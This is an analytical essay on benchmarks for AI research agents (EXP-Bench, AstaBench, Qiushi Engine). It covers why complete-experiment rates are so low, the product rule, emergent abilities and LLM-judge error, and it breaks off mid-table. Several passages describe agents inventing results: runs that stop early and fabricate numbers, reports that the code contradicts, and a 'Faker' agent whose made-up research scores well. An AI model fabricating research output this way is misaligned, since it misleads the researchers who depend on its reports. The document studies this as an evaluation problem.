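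An expert reading the rejected designs could find out whether they were really inadequate. Some probably were, since an agent can write correct code by following the detailed instructions without understanding what the experiment compares. But others may have been adequate and just didn't match the answer key, which could easily happen in the HEAL task on vehicles that share what they detect.

### What falls when the requirements tighten

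Kon and colleagues also show how the average score drops as they add requirements, using only tasks whose code the validator executed. The score is 20.6 per cent with the monitor's check alone and 3.7 per cent when the design and conclusion must also be correct. Adding the implementation requirement lowers it to 0.4 per cent, and adding execution lowers it to 0.2 per cent. They take this as evidence that agents' end-to-end work is brittle.

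The monitor only checks whether a run broke the rules, so the starting figure, an average of its verdicts, must be the share of runs that passed rather than a typical stage score. On this reading, the monitor flagged almost four fifths of the runs, and they dropped out before the quality of the experiment was considered.

This is hard to reconcile with the rule that runs failing the monitor never reach the execution test. Under that rule, every executed run should have passed the monitor, and the sequence should start at 100 per cent. The validator also executed 420 of o3-mini's roughly 430 graded runs, so the monitor can have removed only about ten. Most likely, the validator executed many runs that the monitor had flagged.

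The drop from 20.6 to 0.2 per cent is from runs that followed the rules to runs that also got everything right, not from the average stage to the whole experiment. The monitor accounts for by far the largest loss in percentage points, and some of that loss may come from harmless Git commands.

How much each later requirement lowers the score depends on the order in which Kon and colleagues applied the requirements, so the sequence can't show which stage is the main obstacle. Execution came last and lowered the score only from 0.4 to 0.2 per cent. If it had come first, it would have removed 83 per cent of the runs, because across all seven agents the code passed the execution test in only about 246 of 1,414 runs.

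### Whether the tasks were feasible

A complete-experiment rate near zero would be weak evidence about the agents if nobody could have finished the experiments in 40 minutes on four graphics processors. Kon and colleagues report no human attempts for comparison, and they don't report shrinking any experiments to fit the time limit. Their pipeline ran the original scripts to check that they worked, but the paper doesn't give the running times or the hardware. They deleted an instruction to use eight processors, which made that step less specific but didn't necessarily make the experiment smaller.

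Hardware can explain only a small part of the failures. The dataset's notes list at least eight graphics processors for six of the 51 source papers. They list eight for four of these papers, including one on splitting a model's training across processors and one on training language models to be safe. They list 32 for a paper in which language models improve by playing a word game against themselves, and a recommended 50 for the study of attacks on safety training. The six papers supplied 51 of the 461 tasks, or 11 per cent. Even if all 51 tasks were impossible on four processors, excluding them would raise o3-mini's complete-experiment rate only from 0.48 to about 0.54 per cent.

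The time limit is a more serious concern, because training a model can take days even on suitable hardware. The limit was soft, and one run lasted almost seven hours. Most runs didn't reach it, since at least three quarters of each agent's runs ended within 39 minutes. But these short runs don't show that 40 minutes was enough, because an agent may stop early when it expects the experiment to take too long, and then invent the results.

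With two complete experiments in 420 executed tasks, o3-mini would have a success rate of 20 per cent on feasible tasks only if just ten of the 420 were feasible. That is very unlikely, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote fully correct code that passed the execution test in 35 runs. Only one of those 35 runs, or about 3 per cent, was a complete experiment. A lack of time or hardware is a poor explanation for the other 34, although passing the execution test doesn't guarantee that the agent ran the experiment at full scale.

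The software behind the causality tasks needs no graphics processor, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced correct, working code 67 per cent of the time there, against 15 per cent overall. The lighter computing load may have helped, or the code may have been easier to write. The model still completed none of the nine causality experiments. Tight limits probably lowered the execution and implementation scores in other areas, perhaps by a lot, but they can't fully explain why complete experiments were so rare.

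Testing a few human experts on a sample of the tasks, with the same files, limits and grading, could settle much of this. If the experts also failed to get full marks for design, the answer key would be the problem, and if they ran out of time, the time limit would be.

### Cost and time

Kon and colleagues found little correlation between an agent's performance and its cost or running time. In OpenHands, o3-mini cost $0.55 per task on average and took 25 minutes, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $10.15 and took 34 minutes. These costs cover the main model's input and output tokens, but not the GPUs.

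More time or money may still help. The comparison covers only seven agents, which differ in their models as well as their spending, and no agent worked under two different time limits. The result also depends on the measure of performance. The cheap o3-mini agent leads by one run in complete experiments, but the expensive Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent wrote correct, working code five times as often.

Claude 3.5 Haiku allows a somewhat better comparison because it ran in both scaffolds. It cost about four times as much per task in IterativeAgent as in OpenHands ($2.82 against $0.68), and it produced correct, working code about four times as often (5.4 against 1.3 per cent). However, those rates represent only six and three successful runs, and the scaffolds differ in more than cost. Nova Pro also cost almost four times as much in IterativeAgent, but it produced no correct, working code in either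 scaffold.

### Results from early 2025

Kon and colleagues first published these results on 30 May 2025. In a summary the next month, they took them as a sign of how far AI still was from automating research experiments. That was a reasonable reading of the five models they tested, but all five are now several generations old. The version presented at ICLR in 2026 covers the same seven agents and has the same headline figures. The 0.5 per cent therefore reflects agents from early 2025 and isn't an estimate of what agents can do in late 2026.

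Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaScienceBench*, have since tested much newer models on some of the tasks, but only on the design stage. They took 40 tasks from EXP-Bench and 160 from four other benchmarks, and tested 23 model configurations, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. In the EXP-Bench tasks, the agent proposes an experimental design to a simulated researcher, played by the same model, who can ask for changes before accepting it. A judge then compares the design with the answer key. The agent doesn't have to run an experiment or reach a conclusion, so these tasks can't be used to calculate a new complete-experiment rate.

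The scores are also hard to compare with the design scores of 2025. On 55 tasks in mathematics and computer science, GPT-6 Astra averaged 50.7 out of 100 when the simulated researcher had no particular personality. EXP-Bench supplied 34 of these tasks, and the other 21 came from three benchmarks with different scoring. The agent also had a reviewer, unlike the agents of 2025, and Wu and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra as the judge instead of o3-mini. The newer model may well be much better at design, but this average can't show by how much.

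Wu and colleagues' task selection affects the quality of the answer keys, because they excluded EXP-Bench tasks whose reference design was invalid or didn't match the question. They don't report how many tasks they excluded for this reason, so it is unclear how many of the failures in 2025 came from such tasks.

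## The same gap at higher scores: AstaBench's end-to-end tasks

No agent averaged more than 35 per cent at any stage of EXP-Bench, so it is not surprising that complete experiments were rare. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) found a more interesting gap, among agents that got most of the work right. The best agent met about 70 per cent of the criteria in an average task, but the highest reported rate of complete experiments was 5 per cent.

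AstaBench, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is a suite of 11 benchmarks for scientific work. Two of them, E2E-Bench and E2E-Bench-Hard, have 40 test tasks each and cover a research project end to end ("E2E"), from the task description to the written report. Ai2 calls E2E-Bench the "decathlon" of AI-assisted research. The main score works like a decathlon's, in that strong results on some parts can make up for weak results on others.

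### New experiments instead of replications

EXP-Bench tasks repeat published experiments, whereas E2E-Bench and E2E-Bench-Hard set new ones in natural language processing. To make E2E-Bench, a program repeatedly drew two papers at random from 288 well-cited ones and had a language model propose up to five ideas that combined them. The program then simplified, filtered and ranked the resulting 400 or so ideas. Human experts reviewed the top ideas, discarding some infeasible ones and fixing others with small edits. E2E-Bench-Hard skips the simplification and uses a different generator, which looks for neglected questions within current research trends.

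One E2E-Bench task starts from DAG-ERC, a model that recognises emotions in conversations. The model links each remark to certain earlier ones, following fixed rules about who spoke and in what order. The agent has to link each remark to at most three additional earlier remarks with similar content and test whether the extra links improve recognition. The task description specifies the dataset, baselines, metrics and similarity threshold, and limits the pilot study to 20 conversations. Bragg and colleagues acknowledge that such detailed descriptions only weakly test an agent's ability to come up with ideas and plans.

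The Hard tasks tend to require more comparisons and statistics. In one, the agent compares four ways of prompting a language model to answer questions that take several reasoning steps. It must then run t-tests, calculate effect sizes and estimate confidence intervals. The agent is told to try this on 15 questions, then on 150, and to run the full experiment only after a person has checked the results, so an agent working alone can complete the task with a pilot study.

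These tasks have no original experiment, so the judge has no expected conclusion to compare with the agent's and can only check whether the agent did what the task required. An agent gains nothing by guessing the result, and it can still get full marks if its conclusion is wrong. Zhang and colleagues rank evaluations on five levels by the strength of the claims they support, and put these tasks on the third, which covers how the research was done. They treat the fifth level, for scientific contributions, as a direction for future benchmarks.

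New experiments also avoid some of EXP-Bench's problems. An agent can't recall the missing scripts from its training data, although it may know the models and datasets, and its work doesn't have to match the choices in one original script. But no one has shown that the new experiments can be done. Kon and colleagues' pipeline ran the original scripts for most of their tasks, while Bragg and colleagues relied on reviewers to judge what was feasible.

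### How a step passes

Each task has its own list of criteria, typically 10 to 15, such as using the right dataset or building the right baseline. Bragg and colleagues call these criteria steps. A language model wrote them, and human annotators checked and corrected them. The step score is the share of criteria that an agent met, averaged over tasks. It covers the whole experiment, with no separate scores for design, implementation, execution and conclusion. An agent's step score and complete-experiment rate come from the same verdicts, so comparing them is cleaner than the usual comparison for EXP-Bench, where the best stage scores belong to different agents.

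The agent hands in a report, its code, a log of its actions, and artifacts such as datasets and results files. An LLM judge examines the report, the code and the artifacts separately. For each criterion, it marks each of the three as "met", "failed" or "no evidence either way". The criterion passes only if at least one of them meets it and none fails it. For a criterion such as "The experiment includes the original model as a baseline", this could give:

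| Report | Code | Artifacts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| met | met | met | passes |
| no evidence | met | met | passes |
| met | failed | no evidence | does not pass |
| no evidence | no evidence | no evidence | does not pass |

In the second row, the agent ran the baseline but left it out of the report. In the third, the report describes a comparison that the code doesn't make.

In 16 per cent of the assessments, the report indicated that the agent had met a criterion, but the code or artifacts contradicted it. In another 44 per cent, the report indicated success and nothing contradicted it. The judge therefore rejected more than a quarter of the reported successes. A judge that read only the reports would have passed about 60 per cent of the criteria, instead of about 47 per cent.

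Some of these contradictions may be innocent. An agent might describe a planned step that it never finished. A judge could also mistake omitted material for missing work, because the instructions tell agents to include only part of any large artifact. Bragg and colleagues don't separate these cases from deliberate invention, and they don't break the figure down by agent.

The artifacts were the most informative of the three. Almost every criterion that passed had support in the artifacts, but about a third had no support in the code.

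A human check of 50 verdicts found 92 per cent correct, but even a few errors can matter when a complete experiment needs a dozen favourable verdicts. In some cases the judge was too generous, for example giving credit for a step that the report mentioned only vaguely or for code that missed an important detail of the experiment.

The evidence from AstaBench is also incomplete, because Bragg and colleagues describe no grading step in which anyone reruns the code, and the judge doesn't grade the log. EXP-Bench has a validator that reruns the code and a monitor that checks the log.

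### The results of 2025

Bragg and colleagues report step scores for 22 combinations of agent and model, but complete-experiment rates for only three. With 40 tasks per benchmark, the published rates of 5, 3 and 0 per cent correspond to two, one and no complete experiments.

| Agent and model | E2E-Bench: step score | E2E-Bench: complete | Hard: step score | Hard: complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
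| Asta Panda, Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.5% | 0 of 40 | 68.2% | 1 of 40 |
| Asta CodeScientist, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 65.3% | 2 of 40 | 64.5% | 1 of 40 |
| Faker, GPT-4.1 | 39.2% | 0 of 40 | 25.4% | 0 of 40 |

Panda and CodeScientist are Ai2's own agents for automated research. Panda writes a plan, carries out each step by writing and running code, and makes a new plan if it fails too often. CodeScientist builds experiments using ready-made blocks of code for common operations.

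Panda had the higher step score on E2E-Bench and CodeScientist had more complete experiments, but the counts are too small to show that CodeScientist was better at finishing. The 95 per cent interval is 0.6 to 17 per cent for two successes in 40 runs, and 0 to 9 per cent for none. CodeScientist might have had an advantage on E2E-Bench because its own idea generator produced the tasks. Any such advantage was probably small, since CodeScientist scored almost as well on the Hard tasks, which came from a different system.

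The scaffold made a large difference here too. GPT-5 scored 62.8 per cent on E2E-Bench in a scaffold called Smolagents Coder, but 30.0 per cent in a simpler one called ReAct. On the Hard tasks it scored higher in ReAct, with 42.1 per cent against 30.3 per cent in Smolagents Coder. Panda and CodeScientist also used their own tools. By default, the standard notebook stops waiting for a piece of code after five minutes, which makes it harder for an agent to train a model. Some of the difference between agents may therefore come from their tools.

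### An agent that invents its research

Faker is a control that prompts GPT-4.1 to make up a report, code and artifacts that look like successful research, without doing any of the work. It costs about three cents per task, compared with more than $10 for Panda.

Faker's step scores were surprisingly high. On E2E-Bench it beat 15 of the 21 other combinations of agent and model. It scored 39.2 per cent, ahead of the three other agents that used GPT-4.1. Panda and Smolagents Coder each got 36.6 per cent, and ReAct got 19.3. Inventing an experiment with this model therefore earned at least as many points on E2E-Bench as attempting one. On the Hard tasks, Faker fell behind Panda and Smolagents Coder with the same model, but it still beat ReAct by 25.4 to 14.8 per cent.

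A language model can meet some criteria without running anything, for instance by writing a good function that loads a dataset. Other criteria require results, and Faker can invent a file of numbers that matches its invented report. Comparing the report with the code and artifacts catches an agent that contradicts itself, but Faker makes up all three and can keep them consistent.

A step score of 40 per cent may therefore reflect a lot of honest, unfinished work or none at all. Panda's 70.5 per cent is well above Faker's score of about 39, which is good evidence that doing the work made a difference. The gap of about 31 points may understate how much of Panda's score came from real work, because Panda may also have earned the easy criteria by actually running its experiments.

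Faker completed none of its 80 tasks. This is the right result for an agent that did no research, but it is weak evidence that requiring agents to meet every criterion detects fabrication. An agent that meets only 25 to 39 per cent of the criteria will rarely meet all of them, whether or not it fabricated its results. A harder test would use an agent that could meet 80 per cent of the criteria through fabrication.

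On E2E-Bench, the step score separated the best agent from Faker, the fake agent, while the complete-experiment rate was zero for both. Tracking progress among agents at this level therefore requires the step score, with Faker's score as a reference point.

### Four complete experiments in 2026

A year later, an agent reached a much higher step score. *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a Zhejiang University research system on the 40 Hard test tasks, using a preview of DeepSeek's V4 Pro model. Qiushi Engine met 416 of the 507 required criteria, or 82.1 per cent, and completed four of the 40 tasks. Its official score is 81.6 per cent, because AstaBench gives each task equal weight, however many criteria it has. On average, a task took 9.7 hours and cost about $15.

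The failures were mostly near misses, as the number of criteria missed in each task shows:

| Criteria missed | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| One | 8 |
| Two | 11 |
| Three | 12 |
| Four | 2 |
| Five | 1 |
| Six | 2 |

Scores for single tasks ranged from 50 per cent (six of 12 criteria) to 100 per cent, with a median of 83. In 23 of the 40 tasks, the agent missed at most two criteria.

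The correlation between a task's score and the number of tokens used (the pieces of text a model reads or writes) was almost exactly zero. Qiushi completed one task with 15 million tokens and met only ten of 15 criteria in another with 103 million. Extra computation may still help, since the agent probably used more tokens on the tasks it found difficult.

### What Qiushi missed

Li and colleagues sorted the 91 missed criteria into categories and counted the tasks in which each category occurred. The most frequent were:

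| Category | Tasks affected |
|---|---|
| Repeated runs and statistical tests | 16 |
| Core parts of the method, often needing outside resources | 11 |
| Required metrics | 10 |
| Ablations and sensitivity analyses | 8 |
| A specified model | 3 |

An ablation removes one part of a method to measure how much that part contributes. The outside resources include models, datasets and programming interfaces that the agent could not always access. One task required GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2, and the agent failed several criteria because it lacked access to them.

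The figure for repeated runs is probably too low. Li and colleagues also list missing repeats in two tasks that they counted only under other categories, which would bring the total to at least 18. They suggest that the agent left repeats and ablations until last and then ran short of steps. This is plausible, but only three of the 40 runs hit the step limit, and one of those was a complete experiment, so in many tasks the agent must have stopped on its own.

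Some of these misses damage an experiment much more than others. In two tasks, the only missing criterion was repeated runs. Those experiments worked, but with a single run it is hard to know how far the result depends on chance. Another task was to combine two existing systems for reducing bias, DEBIE and MOMA. The judge found that the agent had implemented neither, yet the agent scored 85 per cent because it met the other 11 criteria. Without the two systems, the experiment can hardly answer its research question. Its step score is still only eight percentage points below that of a task that lacked only repeated runs, and both tasks count as failures in the complete-experiment rate.

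Even a complete experiment may not be very informative. One of the four tested whether a model recognises emotions in dialogue better if it can select relevant common-sense knowledge as it goes. The model's F1 score, which combines two measures of accuracy and has a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.000 to 0.066 depending on the random starting values. A model that performs this badly is a poor test of the idea, and a researcher would probably look for a fault before drawing conclusions. The agent reported the instability. It met all 12 criteria because none required the model to work well.

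Some misses may be due to errors in the task description. One description treats FactCC as a tool that extracts facts from a text, but it is a classifier that checks whether a sentence agrees with a document. Qiushi identified the discrepancy and built the classifier. The judge then marked the FactCC module as not implemented, probably because it didn't fit the description, as Li and colleagues suggest.

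### Comparing 2025 with 2026

Li and colleagues describe their 10 per cent on the Hard tasks as roughly a 3.3-fold improvement over the best published rate of about 3 per cent. That is four complete experiments against one. If both agents had the same underlying success rate, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 36 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent interval for four out of 40 is wide, from 3 to 24 per cent.

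Li and colleagues also used a different judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic released after Bragg and colleagues had published their results. The new judge seems stricter. On the AstaBench leaderboard of 4 September 2026, Panda has 56.5 per cent on the Hard tasks, down from 68.2 in 2025, and CodeScientist has 55.8, down from 64.5. Both agents' costs per task are the same as before to a tenth of a cent, so Ai2 most likely regraded the old outputs instead of running the agents again.

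If so, changing the judge alone moved these scores by about 9 to 12 percentage points. The change probably put Qiushi at a disadvantage in the comparison of complete experiments, because the more lenient judge scored the 2025 agents. A single changed verdict would make Panda's one complete experiment on the Hard tasks incomplete.

The improvement in the step score is much clearer. Qiushi scored 81.6 per cent, against 56.5 for Panda and 65.5 for the next-best entry, a version of ReAct with Claude Opus 4.7. Li and colleagues say the same judge scored all three. The leaderboard compares whole systems, so the cause could be the model, the scaffold or the tools. Qiushi is closed-source and uses its own tools, and the team picked the operating mode it thought suited each task. Average scores were almost the same in the three most-used modes, but each mode was used on different tasks, so this can't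 show whether the choice helped.

Li and colleagues also use Faker's 25.4 per cent as a reference point. That score comes from the old judge and GPT-4.1. A stricter judge would probably lower it, while a newer model might raise it by inventing more convincing research, so the equivalent score in 2026 is unknown. Li and colleagues also give no new complete-experiment rates for the other agents on the leaderboard, so it is unclear whether the ReAct agents with newer models finish more experiments than the agents of 2025 did.

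## How much of the fall comes from requiring everything at once

Qiushi Engine met 82 per cent of its criteria but completed only four of 40 tasks. Some fall from criteria met to tasks completed is unavoidable, because every extra requirement is another way for a run to fail. Multiplying the separate pass rates estimates how large the fall should be. If agents complete far fewer experiments than this predicts, the shortfall needs another explanation.

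### The product rule and its limits

Suppose an agent gets the design right in half of its runs and the code right in half. If a correct design makes correct code neither more nor less likely, half of the runs with a correct design also have correct code. A quarter of all runs then have both. In general, if an agent meets $n$ independent requirements at rates $p_1, \dots, p_n$, it meets all of them at the rate

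$$p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

In real experiments the requirements are rarely independent, and the joint rate can then lie anywhere in this range:

$$\max\bigl(0,\; p_1+\cdots+p_n-(n-1)\bigr)\;\le\;\text{joint rate}\;\le\;\min(p_1,\dots,p_n)$$

The upper limit holds because every run that meets all the requirements also meets the one with the lowest rate. The lower limit comes from the share of runs that fail each requirement, which is $1-p_i$ for requirement $i$. The fewest runs are complete when no run fails more than one requirement. In that case, a share $n-(p_1+\cdots+p_n)$ of the runs is incomplete and the rest are complete. If this expression is 1 or more, it is possible that every run fails at least one requirement, so the lower limit is zero.

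If three requirements are each met 90 per cent of the time, for example, the rate of meeting all three must be between 70 and 90 per cent, and would be about 73 per cent if they were independent. Relative to the rates themselves, the range is much wider when the rates are low. OpenHands with o3-mini had stage scores between 15 and 21 per cent on EXP-Bench, which are compatible with a complete-experiment rate anywhere from 0 to 15 per cent. With four stages, the lower limit stays at zero until the average pass rate exceeds 75 per cent.

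A joint rate above the product of the stage rates means that successes tend to occur in the same runs. If the joint rate is lower than the product, success in one stage tends to go with failure in another, which would suggest that the stages interfere with each other. For instance, an agent that plans carefully may run out of time for the code.

### Expected and observed rates on EXP-Bench

For OpenHands with o3-mini, multiplying the scores for design, implementation and conclusion (0.184 × 0.203 × 0.210) gives an expected rate of about 0.8 per cent. Kon and colleagues observed 1.4 per cent. Including the execution score lowers the expected rate to 0.12 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent observed. The table gives the same calculation for every agent, in per cent, with the expected rate first in each pair.

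| Agent | I·E: expected | I·E: observed | All✓: expected | All✓: observed | All·E✓: expected | All·E✓: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, o3-mini | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.78 | 1.4 | 0.12 | 0.5 |
| OpenHands, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.6 | 14.9 | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| OpenHands, Nova Pro | 5.2 | 0.0 | 0.56 | 0.0 | 0.15 | 0.0 |
| OpenHands, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.74 | 0.0 | 0.07 | 0.0 |
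| OpenHands, DeepSeek R1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.02 | 0.0 | under 0.01 | 0.0 |
| IterativeAgent, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5.2 | 5.4 | 0.03 | 0.0 | under 0.01 | 0.0 |
| IterativeAgent, Nova Pro | 1.8 | 0.0 | under 0.01 | 0.0 | under 0.01 | 0.0 |

The predicted totals are fairly close to the actual ones. The products predict about 59 runs with fully correct, working code, and there were 56. They predict about 13 runs with full marks for everything except execution, and the results by research area show nine. They predict 1.3 complete, working experiments, and there were three. If the expected number were 1.3, three or more would occur about 15 per cent of the time.

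The calculation also accounts for the odd result noted earlier, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote correct, working code in six of the nine causality tasks but completed none of them. Its four stage scores on those tasks multiply to 12 per cent, or about one complete experiment in nine attempts. An agent with that success rate would complete none of the nine about a third of the time.

Nova Pro is the clear exception. The products predict that it would write about three fully correct, working programs in OpenHands and four in IterativeAgent, but Nova Pro wrote none in either. That would happen by chance only about once in a thousand times.

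The likely reason is that partial credit raises an average score above the share of fully correct runs. Nova Pro could have earned its implementation scores with many incomplete programs and no correct one. The products therefore use rates for design and implementation that are too high, and so overstate the success rate expected if the stages were independent.

This makes the good match for the other agents harder to explain. If the predictions are too high and the observed rates still reach them, successes must tend to fall in the same runs. For example, an EXP-Bench task has about 28 graded items. If o3-mini met each one independently a fifth of the time, its chance of full marks on a run would be $0.2^{28}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-20}$. It actually got full marks in six of about 430 runs. Its successes must be heavily concentrated in some runs, while many others presumably contained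 little that the judge could credit.

Some of that concentration comes from averaging over easy and hard tasks. In causality, o3-mini scored 38 per cent for design, 45 for implementation and 44 for conclusion, which multiply to 7.5 per cent. In the applications area, all three scores were 8 or 9 per cent, and their product is 0.06 per cent. Most of the complete runs can therefore come from the easy areas, which raises the overall joint rate above the product of the average scores even if the stages are independent within each area.

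So the close match at the level of stages is partly luck. Partial credit raises the prediction, concentration raises the observed rate, and the two effects are similar in size for several agents.

A smaller problem is that the products mix scores for all graded tasks with execution scores for only some of them. If the executed tasks were easier than the rest, the predictions for them are too low. Another is that the counts are so small that one more success would have raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's complete-experiment rate from 0.4 to 0.9 per cent.

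Even so, multiplying the stage scores would reduce o3-mini's average of 18.7 per cent by a factor of about 160, whereas the actual fall was by a factor of about 40. The fall on EXP-Bench is therefore not evidence, by itself, that agents have a separate difficulty in combining stages. It doesn't show that combining them is easy either, because any such difficulty would already have lowered the stage scores being multiplied.

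### A dozen criteria in one experiment

Bragg and colleagues explain AstaBench's low completion rates with the same arithmetic. If an experiment has about ten steps and an agent succeeds at each 70 per cent of the time, it completes $0.7^{10}$, or about 3 per cent, of its experiments.

The result depends heavily on the number of steps. Li and colleagues counted between 8 and 17 required criteria in each of the 40 Hard test tasks, with an average of 12.7. With 12.7 criteria, an agent that meets each one 70 per cent of the time completes about 1 per cent of its experiments, or less than one task in 40. Panda and CodeScientist together completed four of their 160 attempts on the two benchmarks. Multiplying their step scores gives about one expected completion with 12.7 criteria per task and about three with ten, so they did at least as well as this calculation suggests.

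For Qiushi Engine, the prediction is $0.82^{12.7}$, or 8 per cent. That is about three tasks, and it completed four. The same assumptions also predict how many tasks should have one missed criterion, two missed criteria and so on:

| Criteria missed | Tasks expected | Tasks observed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 | 4 |
| One | 9.0 | 8 |
| Two | 11.5 | 11 |
| Three | 9.0 | 12 |
| Four | 4.8 | 2 |
| Five | 1.8 | 1 |
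| Six or more | 0.6 | 2 |

This is a very good fit for a calculation that assumes every task has 12.7 criteria and every criterion has the same chance of being met. The calculation works criterion by criterion here, unlike on EXP-Bench. Qiushi's misses were spread across the tasks almost as if at random.

Li and colleagues attribute the low completion rates on this benchmark to "compounding failures". The phrase could mean that one failure causes others, and they describe runs where this happened, such as one that couldn't get a dataset and then missed the tests that depended on it. But it could also mean that many separate chances of failure add up, which is enough to explain why only four of the 40 tasks were complete.

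Multiplication doesn't always work this well. Zhang and colleagues give figures for SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming with 65 problems divided into 288 subproblems, an average of about 4.4 each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.0 per cent of the subproblems. If each problem required 4.4 independent successes, the model would solve about 0.3 per cent of whole problems, but it solved 4.6 per cent, or three of the 65. When the model also received the scientific background, it solved 35.4 per cent of the subproblems. The same calculation then gives 1 per cent of whole problems, but the model solved 12.3 per cent.

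SciCode's score falls sharply, from 26.0 to 4.6 per cent, but if success on each part of a problem were independent, the final score would be less than a tenth of that. The model's successes were probably concentrated in problems that were easy or had few parts.

People can also make the opposite mistake and read an all-or-nothing score as an average. Zhang and colleagues mention a test of related-work sections, the parts of a paper that discuss earlier research, in which o3-mini had an initial pass rate of 20 per cent for faithfulness to sources. A section passed only if every citation in it did, so the share of faithful citations could be much higher than 20 per cent. For example, if each section had ten citations, and each citation had an independent 85 per cent chance of being faithful, about 20 per cent of the sections would pass. Some sections also failed because the software couldn't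 parse their citation format.

### Why complete experiments appear late and then multiply

The product rule also predicts how the complete-experiment rate will change as agents improve. With 12.7 independent criteria per task, it rises like this:

| Chance of meeting each criterion | Complete experiments |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02% |
| 60% | 0.2% |
| 70% | 1% |
| 82% | 8% |
| 90% | 26% |
| 95% | 52% |
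| 99% | 88% |

When an agent's per-criterion success rate improves from 50 to 70 per cent, its complete-experiment rate rises by only one percentage point. An improvement from 82 to 95 per cent adds 44 points. Each further point per criterion adds about 0.2 points to the complete-experiment rate at 70 per cent and about seven at 95 per cent.

A small benchmark makes the early part of the curve look even flatter. With 40 tasks, the lowest possible rate above zero is 2.5 per cent. An agent that can complete 1 per cent of such experiments would complete none of the 40 about two thirds of the time, and would then score zero, the same as an agent that can't complete any.

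*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) makes this argument about language models in general. Other researchers had reported "emergent abilities", skills that small models lack and that appear suddenly and unpredictably in larger ones. The paper proposes that many of these sudden jumps come from how the models are scored.

They start from the observation that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as the model grows. In their example, a model with $N$ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) gets a single token right with probability

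$$p = \exp\bigl(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\bigr)$$

where $c$ is positive and $\alpha$ is negative, so that $p$ rises steadily towards 1. If an answer is $L$ tokens long and all of them must be right, the model's accuracy is roughly $p^L$. On a chart with model size on a logarithmic scale, this stays near zero and then shoots up. The number of wrong tokens, roughly $L(1-p)$, improves smoothly over the same range. The formula for accuracy assumes that tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't, but found that the formula still matched the general shape of the published results.

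They tested this on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under all-or-nothing scoring, the ability seemed to appear suddenly when the answer had four or five digits. When they counted wrong tokens in the same outputs instead, the improvement looked gradual. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models, whose low success rate had looked like zero on the smaller test, were right more often than chance.

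In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods. One gives credit only for an exact match with the right answer, and the other only if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option in a multiple-choice question.

One objection to partial credit is that it can reward useless answers. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Jason Wei, who had compiled a list of emergent abilities, says that only the right answer matters in arithmetic. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of adding 4237 and 5487, which makes 9724. A model that answers 2724 gets only one token wrong, but its answer is off by 7000.

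Research has the same problem. Qiushi Engine scored 85 per cent on a task that involved combining two systems, although according to the judge it had implemented neither. The complete-experiment rate is closer to what matters to someone who wants to leave an agent alone with an experiment, even if that rate rises abruptly. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is about forecasting. Agents may still be improving during a long run of near-zero results, and the rate can rise suddenly without any new skill.

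The computer scientist Tianshi Li raised a different objection in Quanta Magazine, that the argument doesn't explain how to predict which measures will jump or when. For AstaBench, the product rule answers part of this objection, because the complete-experiment rate can be roughly predicted from the step score and the number of criteria, as the figures for Qiushi show. But the product rule doesn't help forecast the step score itself.

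Other critics argue that some jumps are real. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracks language models' performance during training on two collections of multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. Performance begins to improve only once a model's prediction error on its training text falls below a certain level. The same is true when performance is measured by the probability the model gives the correct answer, or by the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the truth. Both measures can change gradually, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the turning point.

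*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from models that differ only in the random seeds used in training. The models learned addition and were then tested on numbers of a different length. Their scores formed two clusters, which remained when a continuous measure of the worst error in each answer replaced exact matching.

The survey also questions the test for emergence that Schaeffer and colleagues applied to BIG-Bench. If four models of increasing size scored 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent, the result would fall below the test's threshold, although most people would call the rise from 20 to 90 per cent a jump.

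These replies show that a skill can sometimes improve abruptly, but when a task has a dozen requirements, the complete-experiment rate will still rise steeply even if every underlying skill improves slowly. If some skills also jump, the rise will be steeper. Neither AstaBench nor EXP-Bench has results from enough successive agents, graded in the same way, to tell whether a steep rise comes only from combining many requirements or also from jumps in skill.

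### Errors in grading multiply too

So far the calculations have assumed that the judge is always right. But a single mistaken refusal is enough to spoil a complete experiment.

*ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks for agents, gives an idea of how often this could happen. Human annotators graded a sample of criteria without seeing the LLM judge's verdicts. The judge failed 16 of the 202 criteria that the annotators considered met, or about 8 per cent. If a judge made this mistake independently on each of 12.7 criteria, a flawless experiment would get full marks only about 35 per cent of the time ($0.92^{12.7}$).

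A flawless run on a typical EXP-Bench task, which has 28 items, would get full marks about 10 per cent of the time. The true figure is unknown. The benchmark's judge grades a whole design or implementation at once, so its mistakes may well come in groups, which would deny full marks to fewer flawless runs than the same number of scattered mistakes.

Wrongly granted marks have the opposite effect, because they can turn an incomplete experiment into a complete one. The ShellBench judge passed 12 of the 76 criteria that the annotators considered unmet, or about 16 per cent. If an agent really meets a share $q$ of its criteria, a judge with both kinds of error will credit it with

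$$0.92\,q + 0.16\,(1-q)$$

Raising this to the power of 12.7 gives the complete-experiment rate that the benchmark would report:

| Criteria really met | True complete rate | Reported complete rate |
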